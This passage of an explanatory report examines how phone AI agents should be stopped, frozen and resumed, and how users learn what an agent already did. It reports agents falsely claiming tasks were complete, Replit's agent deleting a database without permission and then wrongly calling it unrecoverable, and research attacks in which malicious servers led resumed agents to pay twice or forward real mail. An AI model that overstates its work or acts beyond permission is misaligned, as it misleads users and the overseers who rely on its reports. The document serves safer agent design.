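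A preview may also omit the most important action. TaskVM plans its rollback only from actions it has recorded as completed, and it records them after checking the result. If the user taps Stop just after the agent presses "Place order", the agent has seen no result, so the order would probably be missing from the plan. The user could approve every item on the list, see the rollback succeed and still have an active order for two pizzas. To prevent that, the agent would have to list the order's outcome as unknown and check the pizza app before offering to cancel the order.

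## Freezing the task and resuming it later

A rollback makes the agent act again just after the user has told it to stop. A freeze avoids this by halting the agent and leaving the draft, the order and the settings as they are. This is probably the right response for someone who tapped Stop because the phone was ringing, since the agent can continue after the call. But the restaurant keeps cooking while the agent is paused, and the longer the pause lasts, the less the apps will match the agent's record of them.

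### What a freeze can hold still

An agent's maker can hold three things still: the loop, the screen and the record of the task.

The agent's loop is the easiest part to freeze. The software stops asking the model for new actions and doesn't send any it has already received. An action in progress still finishes, as it does after any other stop.

The screen is harder to freeze because, in Android's screen automation, the agent needs an open session to keep working in its virtual window. Keeping a half-filled form ready for the agent therefore also leaves the agent able to tap, and the user has to trust the agent's own software not to act. If the session ends, or Android closes the assistant to free memory, the form may disappear.

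The record contains the user's request, the steps the agent has completed and the approvals it has received. It takes up little space, and the agent can save it to the phone's storage, where it survives a restart. If the agent keeps only this record, it has to reopen the app later and find where it left off.

The rest of the task lies outside the freeze:

| Outside the freeze | What may happen during the pause | What the resumed agent may face |
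|---|---|---|
| Basket | The shop empties it, or an item sells out | An incomplete order |
| Price | A discount ends, or the delivery fee rises | A total the user never approved |
| Sign-in | The app or website signs the user out | A login page where the form used to be |
| Placed order | The restaurant cooks it and a courier collects it | An order that costs more to cancel |
| Other people | Maya makes other plans for dinner | A task that no longer makes sense |

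Google saves the sign-in details from Spark's remote browser for later sessions, but Gemini may delete them to protect the user's privacy. The user then has to sign in again.

When a paused agent resumes, it can pay a price the user never approved. Suppose the user approves the pizzas at $32, after a $6 discount that ends at 7:30, and pauses the agent before it places the order. At 8:00 the same basket costs $38. An agent whose record contains only "order approved" will pay the $38. If the record includes the approved price and address, the agent can notice the difference and ask the user.

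Freezing can also cost the user money if the agent has already placed an order. In the Friday timetable, the user can no longer get any refund for the pizzas four minutes after the stop, so a user who freezes the task at 7:02 and thinks about it for ten minutes will have to pay for them.

### Pausing, taking over and ending

People who tap Stop may want to pause the task, take it over, or end it. Someone who needs the phone for a call wants a pause. Someone who sees the agent struggling with an address form may want to fill it in by hand. Someone who has decided to cook instead of ordering food wants the task to end.

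| | Pause | Take over | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's loop | Waits | Waits while the user works | Finishes for good |
| The app's screen | Stays open if possible | Passes to the user | Can close |
| The record of the task | Needed for resuming | Needed if the user hands the task back | Useful only as history |
| The remaining steps | Wait | The user does them or hands them back | Never run |

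Google's help page for Spark says users can pause and resume a schedule. Separately, when a task is running in the remote browser, they can press "Take over task", do some steps themselves and then press "Go back to Gemini".

When the user hands the task back, the agent has no record of what the user did in between. Suppose the user takes over, finishes the text to Maya, sends it and hands the task back. The text box is now empty, just as it was before the agent began typing. An agent that looks only at the box will write the message again, so it also has to read the conversation above it.

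Voice agents also need to distinguish ending a conversation from stopping a task, because a user can stop talking to the agent and still want the work to continue. *Richard* (Chen, 2026) describes an Android prototype with separate controls for ending the conversation, muting the agent and cancelling the task. Ending the conversation leaves the task running. In one test, a script closed the connection during a programming task and the agent kept working, though it later failed when the AI model stopped responding.

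Richard also has an unusual rule for corrections. If the user changes the request while the agent is working, the software records the change but lets the current attempt finish under the old request. It then asks for confirmation before starting a second attempt. This rule is reasonable for a program the agent can rewrite, but a poor one for the Friday errand. If the user corrected Maya's house number, the agent would send the pizzas to the wrong house before asking whether to use the new address. A phone agent should hold back any order or payment that the correction might affect.

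### Stop categories for machines

Engineers have long had to decide what an industrial machine should do when somebody stops it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, a guide from the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them. The last column below adds the nearest equivalent for a phone agent, which is not part of the standard.

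| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent for a phone agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | The phone kills the agent's process |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The agent makes the current step safe, then its session ends |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The agent waits with its session and window open |

Cutting the power at once can be dangerous because a motor without power can keep turning. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that the motor coasts down unless something stops it mechanically, whereas in a category 1 stop the drive slows it before the power goes off. In an invented example, a heavy saw blade might coast for 40 seconds but stop in 5 if the motor brakes it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter the machine's work area while it is coasting.

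A machine may also need power to hold something up. If an electromagnet is carrying a steel plate, cutting its power drops the plate. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation therefore requires that machines not drop or throw out a piece they are holding when the power fails. It also requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger or allow protective movements.

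A phone agent can also be partway through a task, such as placing an order, for which it has turned off the user's VPN. Killing the agent then leaves the VPN off. A category 1 stop would give the agent a few seconds to turn the VPN back on before its session ended.

The comparison is weak here because an agent that keeps acting after a stop may make a new mistake, whereas a brake can only slow the saw. The agent's closing steps would have to be a short list fixed in advance and run by ordinary code, with no AI model choosing them.

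A freeze corresponds to a category 2 stop. According to *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is only for changing a machine's operating mode. The Machinery Regulation also requires the machine to monitor a stop that leaves the power on. By the same reasoning, a freeze suits a user who wants to take a call, but a user who sees the agent paying a stranger needs its session closed.

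Neither kind of stop reaches the pizza company. The Machinery Regulation addresses a similar problem by requiring that, when machines work together, their stop controls can also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. The builder of a production line can wire its machines to one button, but a phone agent's maker has no such connection to a restaurant.

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to some AI systems. Under *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, and the phrase would be hard to apply to a recruitment agent that halted after sending rejections to half the applicants.

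Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and systems intended for certain uses in eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that orders pizzas is unlikely to qualify, but one sold for choosing between job applicants probably would, even if a person approved its decisions.

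The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment moved them to December 2027 for the eight areas and August 2028 for products.

### Taking up a changed task

A user who comes back to a paused task may want something slightly different. *When Users Change Their Mind*, published in April 2026, tested how well web agents handle such changes, using a benchmark called InterruptBench. The benchmark contains 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a system for managing a shop's pages.

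The researchers first ran each agent on an incomplete or mistaken request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and, 60% of the way through, inserted a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. The agent continued from the page it had reached. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the messages, and the researchers checked by hand that each task needed its message.

This table shows the share of tasks each model completed correctly. The first two columns come from runs where the message added one requirement. The last column comes from separate runs with three messages of mixed kinds.

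| Model | Requirement never sent | Requirement sent midway | Three messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

These scores don't show how much harm an interruption does. The agents in the first column never received the full request, so they were bound to fail most tasks. A fairer comparison would give the agent the full request at the start. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Opus failed 45% of the tasks because of the interruption or because the tasks were hard. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

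Action counts are more informative about resuming. Runs with an added requirement averaged within one action of runs without it. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. This suggests that successful agents usually built on their earlier work instead of starting again.

Building on earlier work is risky when part of it is out of date. The web agent that reported travel times for the wrong trip was building on earlier work. In such a task, an agent can acknowledge the user's new starting point and still give the wrong answer, because the site keeps the old route until somebody changes the form.

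All of these agents had an advantage over one that resumes after a plain stop, because they received a message describing what had changed. A user who taps "Resume" an hour later sends no such message, so the agent has to find out for itself that the discount has ended or that Maya has replied.

### Old memory in a changed world

An agent paused in the phone's working memory keeps a full record of what it did. If the phone restarts, the agent has to resume from a checkpoint, a copy of that record saved earlier. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) studied what happens when agents resume this way in five systems used to build or run them, none of them on a phone. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state, but it doesn't undo anything that has since changed at the bank, the mail service or anywhere else outside the agent.

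A resumed agent can repeat something it has already done. In one attack Wu and colleagues built, the agent paid an invoice and then asked another server for the receipt. The attacker controlled that server and made it return an error, so the agent never recorded the payment. After a restore, the agent paid again under the same approval. An ordinary network failure at that moment could have the same effect.

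A restored agent may also repeat an authorised action in the wrong place. In another attack, the user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. The agent created the rule there, then selected the user's real mailbox for a harmless check. A malicious service made the check fail, and the user restored the task to the point just before the agent created the rule. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the agent created the rule again there, and the new rule forwarded the user's real mail.

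A phone agent could make this mistake without any attacker. Suppose it selects Maya's address in the pizza app and the user then pauses it. During the pause, the user opens the app and switches the address back to home. The agent's record still marks the address step as complete, so the agent resumes at "Place order" and sends Maya's pizzas to the user.

To see how common such problems are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of the five systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run. In 11% of the 1,735 runs, the agent relied on something outside the checkpoint that had changed. In 2.3%, the agent had lost its record of a lasting effect. Few of the tasks involved outside services, so the second problem would probably be more common in phone errands.

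In 68% of runs, the agent did something different in an important way when it repeated the steps after the checkpoint. This makes repeated actions harder to catch. If the resumed agent chooses another restaurant, neither restaurant will recognize the second dinner as a duplicate.

An agent can't avoid all this by changing when it saves its record. If it sends the $40 transfer and then records it, a failure between the two steps leaves the money sent but unrecorded, so the resumed agent sends it again. If it records the transfer first, a failure between the steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened, so the resumed agent skips it.

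Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, deliberately causing a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first led to a wrong result in 90 workflows, and recording first in 93. These results show that neither order is safe when a failure occurs between the steps, but they don't measure how often real agents fail at that point.

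Wu and colleagues recommend using something outside the checkpoint, such as a service that recognises repeated requests or a lasting record of each effect. An agent working through screens could at least log "about to send $40 to Maya" before the tap and "sent" after the confirmation. If it resumes and finds only the first entry, it can't tell whether the payment went through, and it has to check the payment app before doing anything else.

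The wording of the record also matters. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on when the agent read them. They advise saving exact values. For example, "silent until 9" means 9 p.m. when it is written on Friday evening, but an agent that resumes at 8 on Saturday morning could read it as 9 a.m. and silence the phone for an hour.

### What a Continue button restarts

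Users often can't see which version of a task they are about to resume. Two of the coding-agent incidents Yan collected involved a "Continue" button. In one, a person using Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding program, resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and finished the work. After two more restarts, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint was showing with a Continue button. The person didn't press it, because it might have repeated finished work that had real effects.

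In the other incident, a safety check blocked the agent. The user reviewed the block and pressed Continue, but this made no difference. According to the logs, the run ended the same way 15 times. The last eight attempts each lasted four to eight seconds, and the agent used no tools in any of them.

Yan recommends that a program show what resuming will repeat before it offers the button. That would have helped the first user, who needed to know where the task would restart. The second user needed to know that the block was still in place.

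Under Google's rules of August 2026, turning Spark back on automatically restarted its tasks. Turning it off deleted the remote browser's saved data, including sign-ins, so a shopping task could restart in a browser that was no longer signed in to the shop. Spark is supposed to ask before it buys anything or sends a message, which limits the damage.

Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it deliberately. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. A similar rule for phone agents would let a daily news summary resume on its own but hold a half-finished purchase until the user asked to continue. After its server restarts, Richard marks the tasks that were running as interrupted and does not rerun them automatically, to avoid repeating changes in outside services.

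### Before resuming the Friday errand

Suppose the user froze the errand at 7:02 and taps "Resume" at 7:45. The agent's record lists the phone as silenced, the pizzas as ordered, the transfer as pending and the text to Maya as half typed. Each entry was correct at 7:02 but may not be now, so the agent has to check all four before it does anything else.

| Part of the errand | What to check | Why the record is not enough |
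|---|---|---|
| Silenced phone | The current sound setting and the time | The user may have turned the sound on to take a call |
| Pizzas | The order's status and address in the order history | The restaurant may have cancelled, or the user may have done so |
| $40 transfer | The recipient, amount and status in the payment history | The transfer may have gone through, failed or come back |
| Text to Maya | The text box and the conversation above it | The user may have edited the draft or already sent it |

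The agent can do these checks by reading, without changing anything. If each check takes three steps of 6 seconds, all four take 72 seconds. That is a long time to wait for the agent to finish a text message, but much less trouble than making a transfer twice.

If the pizza app asks for a sign-in, the agent should leave the order's status as unknown until the user has signed in, because the login page isn't evidence that the order failed. If the restaurant has cancelled, the agent should not simply order again, because the user approved the earlier price and delivery time, and Maya may have eaten by 7:45.

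Suppose all four checks go well. The phone is still silent, Maya has both the pizzas and the money, and the draft text is as the agent left it. The only step left is to finish the draft, which begins "Pizza's on its way". That is out of date because the pizzas arrived five minutes ago, so the agent should show the user the draft and ask whether to rewrite or delete it.

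## How users find out what the agent already did

Before an agent resumes the Friday errand, it has to find out what happened to the pizzas, the $40, the text and the phone's sound. A user who doesn't plan to resume needs the same information, because the order and the transfer continue either way. Four sources can provide it, but each is incomplete.

| Source | What it might show on Friday | What it can miss |
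|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "I ordered two pizzas and sent Maya $40" | Anything the agent misread, assumed or left out |
| A log of the agent's actions | A tap on "Place order" at 7:00 | What the pizza company did after the tap |
| The apps' own records | A $32 order in the order history | Changes that leave no entry, and orders that have not appeared yet |
| A separate check of the screens | The order page as it looks now | Anything the app doesn't display, or displays on a page nobody opened |

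### The agent's own account

The agent's account is the easiest to read because it covers all the apps at once in plain sentences, though it is also the least reliable. Google warns that Gemini may confirm a task that is not done, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

The closest measurement for phones comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested nine agents on 256 tasks in MobileGym, a simulated phone. They counted how often an agent declared a task complete when it wasn't. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the lowest possible share of "complete" declarations that were false.

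| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks falsely declared complete | False share of "complete" declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.0% | At least 37% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 33.6% | At least 39% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 34.0% | At least 43% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 39.6% | At least 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.4% | 15.9% | At least 63% |

The smallest model has the lowest rate of false declarations in the middle column, but only because it rarely declared a task complete. Many of the tasks were hard, and an agent that only did something simple, such as ordering pizza, would probably do better. Even so, a user who believed the best agent in this test when it reported a task done would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

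*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents claim when they have failed. In one set of tasks, agents handled email, calendars, payments, music and shopping by writing code instead of tapping screens. Of the 1,879 failures in which the agent stated an outcome, it claimed success in 75.8%. The rate was 65.2% for shopping on a simulated Amazon and 94.5% for music on a simulated Spotify. The models in this part of the study date from 2024. These figures exclude 3,120 runs in which the agent broke off without stating an outcome, which are the runs most like a task stopped partway.

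Newer models still overstate their work, at least when they review files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. They used a lenient test, counting a review as complete if the agent had seen at least one distinctive line of every file. Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs were incomplete. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Together, these two groups made up between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of a model's incomplete runs.

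Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The equivalent on a phone would be an agent that reports that everything on the grocery list is in the basket after adding two thirds of it.

Many false reports come from treating a step as the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims that went beyond the step a coding agent had completed or the limited test it had passed. In one, the agent assured the user that a program would start normally, although its test had never run the program's actual services. A phone agent makes the same mistake if it taps "Place order" and reports that it has ordered the pizzas.

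A misleading reply from a website can have the same effect. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that submitted a return to an online shop. The researchers forged a success message in reply, and the agent declared the job finished without opening the order to check its status.

In all of these tests, the agent ended the task itself, so the figures don't measure how accurately an agent describes a task that the user stopped. An interrupted agent has no reason to report that the whole task is complete, but it can wrongly report that an action was stopped. Joshi's desktop agent reported a command as aborted, and the command then finished.

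### The Replit case

An agent can also be wrong about whether its actions are reversible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted a database without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts that the agent told Lemkin nobody could restore the data. This was false, as Replit's system had saved checkpoints and the data was restored.

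Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated its answer. To fix this, the company had the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. This is sensible because what an agent can restore depends on the product around it, and the agent's memory of the task may not include that information.

Wrongly telling a user that something is impossible can do as much harm as wrongly telling them it is done. If a phone agent says at 7:02 that the pizza order can't be canceled, the user may put the phone away and miss a full refund that was still available. The cancellation terms in the pizza app are more reliable than the agent's answer.

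### The log

A log is a list of the agent's actions, recorded by its software as they happen. Because the model doesn't generate the log, it can include a tap that the agent's account leaves out. For an agent that works through the screen, though, an entry may contain only a screen position and a time. Somebody then has to match it to a screenshot to learn that the tap landed on "Place order".

Even a perfect log records only what happens inside the agent's software. It can show that the agent tapped "Place order" at 7:00, but not whether the pizza company accepted the order. If an action takes effect after the stop, as in Khan's tests, the log may already have closed.

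A log can still be used to check an agent's account of what it did and saw. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built a checker that lets an agent declare a task complete only if every claim in its answer points to a valid entry in the log. Ordinary code then recalculates the answer from those entries. In 66 runs that started from unfinished work, the checker never let the agent finish on an unsupported claim, while an existing control program allowed it 40 times. Agents using the checker also finished at least as many tasks properly, though runs took about 2.3 seconds longer on average.

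Liu's tasks were lookups and calculations on invented data, with no orders or messages. The checker also assumes the log is true, so, as Liu notes, it can certify what the recorded evidence supports but not what happened in the outside world. For the pizza order, it could block the sentence "the order went through" if the log held only a tap, which would be useful after a stop.

Users rarely see the raw log, only a display built from it, which can be wrong even when the log is right. Yan traced one such fault in Codex Desktop. When people resumed an interrupted task, the history on the screen jumped back to an older point, although the later work was still in the saved file. The program had skipped an entry because a usage figure in it read 82.0 instead of 82, and the displayed history then stopped advancing. People risked redoing work they had finished.

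Gemini Spark, the agent now called Tasks, has a work panel that shows users what it has done. According to Google, the panel lists each step as completed, current or planned, along with the files Gemini has read or changed. The help page describes no label for a step that the user interrupted before its result was known, such as a tap on "Place order" followed immediately by a stop.

### The apps' own records

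The app's order history is the best evidence of whether the pizza company has an order, because it shows the records the company uses to fill orders. The same goes for the payment app's list of transfers and the sent folder for emails. Google already tells users who want to reverse something Spark has done in Gmail, Calendar or Docs to follow the link in Spark's confirmation and make the change in the service itself.

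These records have gaps. Silencing the phone or replacing a default address leaves no entry in any history. A user who checks only the sent folder could miss a half-typed text. The order history doesn't show whether the user or the agent placed an order, so if the user had ordered from the same restaurant earlier that evening, the two entries might look alike except for the time.

New entries can also take a moment to appear, and an error message elsewhere can contradict them. In one of the coding incidents Yan collected, one part of the program reported an error although another part had already made the change. The error prompted the person to try again, which created duplicate work. A user who sees "Something went wrong" in the pizza app should therefore check the order history before ordering again.

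Advani's study provides tentative evidence that it helps to let users check outcomes themselves. In its simulated airline and retail customer service tasks, only the agent could change the records, and it falsely claimed success in just under half of its failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the outcome, and the share was only 3%. Advani treats this as a lead to follow up, since only one group of tasks let the customer check, and it differed from the others in several ways.

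### A separate check of the screens

Some software, such as TaskVM, uses a separate call to an AI model to judge from fresh screenshots what the agent achieved. The checker's accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. Advani gave five AI models the transcripts of agents' work and asked whether each task had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best model would have picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' confident closing messages misled the models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer checkers that read the agent's words are also likely to repeat the agent's errors.

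Checkers that look at screens do better but still make mistakes. Wu and colleagues ran phone agents on a real phone and had an AI model judge 118 of the runs from what was on the screen. When people reviewed the verdicts, they found 12 errors, including eight where the model passed a task that had failed. A different model also made 12 errors on the same runs, some of them different from the first model's. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable for checking a grocery basket, but not for deciding whether to send Maya another $40.

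Some facts never appear on the screen. Yang and colleagues give the example of a booking page that shows a new date. The page proves that the app displays the change, but not that the airline has processed the related refund. Likewise, "Transfer sent" in the payment app doesn't show that Maya's bank has the money.

Checking an app's screens can change something in the app. Opening the conversation with Maya to check it may mark her latest message as read. The checker may also have to tap through several pages to find the order, even though the user has just told the agent to stop tapping.

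### When people noticed in 30 coding incidents

These sources help only if somebody looks at them in time. There is no comparable study of phone users, but Yan used public reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and post problems, to examine when people noticed trouble with three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI). Yan asked what people had expected an agent to do, how they noticed that it had done something else, and what they did then.

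A first search found 137 reports, and Yan read 16 of them in full. A wider search found 1,161. A script ranked these by how clearly they described a consequential action, an expectation of control and an attempt to step in, and Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports. To be included, a report had to describe what the user wanted, the limit the user was relying on, an action or change with real consequences, and a failure of that limit or of a control the user tried. Thirty incidents met these criteria.

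| When the person noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before the agent started | 0 |
| While the agent was acting | 9 |
| Once it had acted, but before this led to anything else | 5 |
| Only once there was damage | 16 |

| Whether stepping in contained the problem | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Fully | 6 |
| Partially | 8 |
| Not at all | 8 |
| Nobody tried | 5 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Yan chose incidents whose reports were detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, and warns against using these counts to estimate how often agents fail or to compare the products. The selection rule also helps explain the zero in the first table. Someone who spots a bad command and refuses it in time has no consequences to describe, so the case would not have qualified.

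Yan classified all the incidents alone, with suggestions from an AI assistant, and never did a planned second pass to check that the classifications were consistent. Several incidents came from the same software fault. Each new batch of reports still contained new kinds of fault, so a longer search would probably have found more.

Two incidents show how people can miss what an agent did, because in both the evidence existed well before anyone had a reason to look for it. In one, a Claude Code agent wrote an invisible character into a text file. The damaged file went into the shared project and its backups, and the person noticed days later, when another tool stopped treating it as text. In the other, a user had limited an hourly job to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs.

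Intervening often failed because people used the nearest control, which stopped the visible symptom but not its cause. One person stopped a stalled step in Codex Desktop, but the next message restarted it. The user who typed "STOP" to Gemini CLI ended the edits but triggered the revert. Yan concludes that what a stop leaves behind matters more than whether there is a stop button.

Most of these people were experienced programmers who could read logs and sometimes the agent's source code. Yan hypothesises that the same problems will be harder for users of consumer agents. Phone users have fewer records to consult, but they can often recognise the consequences more easily, such as when an unwanted courier arrives at the door.

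### Whether a better display helps

Yang and colleagues tested whether people understand a task better when they see the state of the apps instead of a chat with the agent. Each of the 37 participants, mostly students and researchers, used two displays. One showed the agent's screen with a chat beside it. The other, TaskVM, listed the values in the apps next to the values the user had asked for.

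Both displays played the same prepared recordings of an agent, with the same errors at the same moments, so any difference in results came from the display or the participants. At some points the researchers asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then asked them three questions about the task, including which changes had taken effect.

| | Chat | Display of app state |
|---|---|---|
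| Average confidence | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| All three answers correct | 45.0% (9 of 20) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Rated ability to stop and redirect the agent, out of 7 | 4.43 | 5.68 |
| Interventions that had worked by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time taken to intervene | 65.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds |

Participants were equally confident with the chat and with TaskVM's display of app state, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 percentage points with the chat and 13 with TaskVM. That difference is weak evidence, because only eight people answered such questions under both conditions. Three of them did better with TaskVM, two did better with the chat, and three did equally well.

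The ratings are stronger evidence. Of the 37 participants, 23 rated TaskVM higher for stopping and redirecting the agent, and seven rated the chat higher. But interventions worked equally often with both displays. Yang and colleagues interpret the equal success rates only as a sign that neither display had the easier tasks. Because the study used a recording, it can't show whether TaskVM would have helped people stop a live agent more effectively.

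Both intervention times were also longer than the one minute in which the Friday user could still get a full refund, though the difference between them could be due to chance. The study's tasks were more complicated than cancelling a pizza, so the times don't carry over directly. But they suggest that a user may need more than a minute to work out what to do from a general display, and that the most urgent item should be the easiest to find.

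### What a stop report needs

A stop report should save the user from consulting all four sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, recommends a Stop button that halts the agent and summarises the work completed. That is a good start, but the summary would leave out the half-typed text and any order the agent had submitted without seeing a result. Yan goes further, asking that the software separate completed actions from cancelled ones and mark any change it has retried so that another attempt can't duplicate it.

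After a phone errand, the agent's report has to list what the agent did, with the exact amount, recipient and address, because the user can't spot a wrong house number from "pizzas ordered" alone. It should also include changes the user never asked for, such as turning on location. The report has to cover what the agent did not do as well, since the user might otherwise assume that it texted Maya to explain the pizzas.

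The report should list actions with an unknown outcome separately. Listing an unconfirmed pizza order as done could leave Maya without dinner, while listing it as not done could lead the user to order again and end up with four pizzas. For each such action, the report should include the last thing the agent saw and advice to check before repeating it.

For each effect, the user also needs to know whether it can still be undone, until when, and at what cost. The deadline is often an event, such as a restaurant's confirmation, and nobody can predict exactly when it will happen, so a countdown would be falsely precise. This information should come from the app or the company's terms, given what happened when Replit's agent answered from memory.

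Each item in the report should link to the app's own record, so that the user can check the claim and act on it there. For a repeating task, the report should also show how many times it has run and when it will run next, which would have exposed the job that ran 116 times.

Here is a stop report for the Friday errand. It assumes that the agent silenced the phone with a Do Not Disturb setting that ends at 9, and that the pizza company's terms match DoorDash's.

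> **Stopped at 7:02. One item is urgent.**
>
> **Two pizzas, $32: ordered** for 14 Elm Street. The restaurant had not confirmed at 7:02. You can cancel for a full refund until it confirms or a courier takes the order. *Open order*
>
> **$40 to Maya: submitted at 7:01, outcome unknown.** The app last showed it as pending. Don't send it again before checking. You may still be able to cancel. *Open payment*
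>
> **Text to Maya: not sent.** An unfinished draft is in the conversation. *Open draft*
>
> **Phone: silent until 9:00.** *Open sound settings*

The pizzas are listed first because their refund deadline is the earliest, even though the agent silenced the phone before ordering them. The transfer counts as unknown because the "pending" status the agent saw doesn't show whether Maya will get the money.

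If the user had tapped Stop a second after the agent pressed "Place order", the first item would have to change:

> **Two pizzas, $32: outcome unknown.** The agent tapped "Place order" at 7:00, and you stopped it before a result appeared. Don't order again before checking. *Open order history*

Ordinary code can fill in most of this from the log and the apps' records. The model might help with the wording, but it should not decide which heading an item goes under, since agents tend to overstate when making that choice.

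### Length, privacy and timing

The sample is roughly a hundred words long and takes about half a minute to read, but the user has only one minute to cancel the pizzas for free. A phone notification also shows only the first few lines, so the heading and the pizza order have to make sense on their own, with the rest one tap away. An errand with 30 groceries needs a count, such as "22 of 30 items in the basket", with a link to the full list.

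Cutting the notice too much leaves out information the user needs. "Task stopped" fits on one line but doesn't mention the money. If there is room for only two items, the notice should list the two that will cause the most harm if the user ignores them, even if the agent completed other steps more recently.

Reading the report aloud works badly for the same kind of errand. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were announcing results. All five answered questions mid-announcement, but they were less likely to resume the announcement after a question than after a simple pause. Gemini resumed 90% of the time after a pause and still had an omission rate of 43%. A user who interrupts with "cancel the pizzas" might never hear about the $40, so a spoken report needs a written copy.

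Other people may read a written report that appears on the lock screen. If the phone is on a table at work, "$40 to Maya" would show colleagues whom the user pays, and a stopped pharmacy order could reveal far more. Android lets an app supply a separate version of a notification for the lock screen. For the Friday errand, it could read "Task stopped. One item needs attention soon", with names and amounts visible only after the user unlocks the phone. Leaving out the urgency too would add little privacy, and the user might miss the refund.

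In the Friday errand, the agent has silenced the phone. The user is holding it when they tap Stop, so the first report can appear on the screen, but an update two minutes later may arrive silently and go unread until 9. The agent's maker could let urgent updates make a sound anyway, but a user who stopped the errand because a film was starting would not want the interruption.

The first report needs updates because it often comes too early. Suppose the agent taps "Place order" at 7:00:10, the user taps Stop at 7:00:11, and the order appears in the order history at 7:00:15. A check at 7:00:13 finds no order. If the report then lists the pizzas as not ordered, the user may order again and pay $64.

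Finding the order confirms that it was placed, but not finding it is inconclusive until enough time has passed for it to appear. If the software doesn't find the order, it should send the report immediately, list the outcome as unknown, and check again after, say, 10 seconds, 30 seconds and two minutes. A text waiting for a signal may need longer. Each version of the report should show the time of its latest check so that the user can tell a fresh report from an old one.

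These later checks need access to the apps after the user has stopped the agent. A direct, read-only connection to the order history would provide it safely. If the agent can only operate an app by tapping, checking again would mean starting a new session. In that case, the software should leave the pizzas under "unknown", show when the agent last viewed the app, and let the user open the order history.
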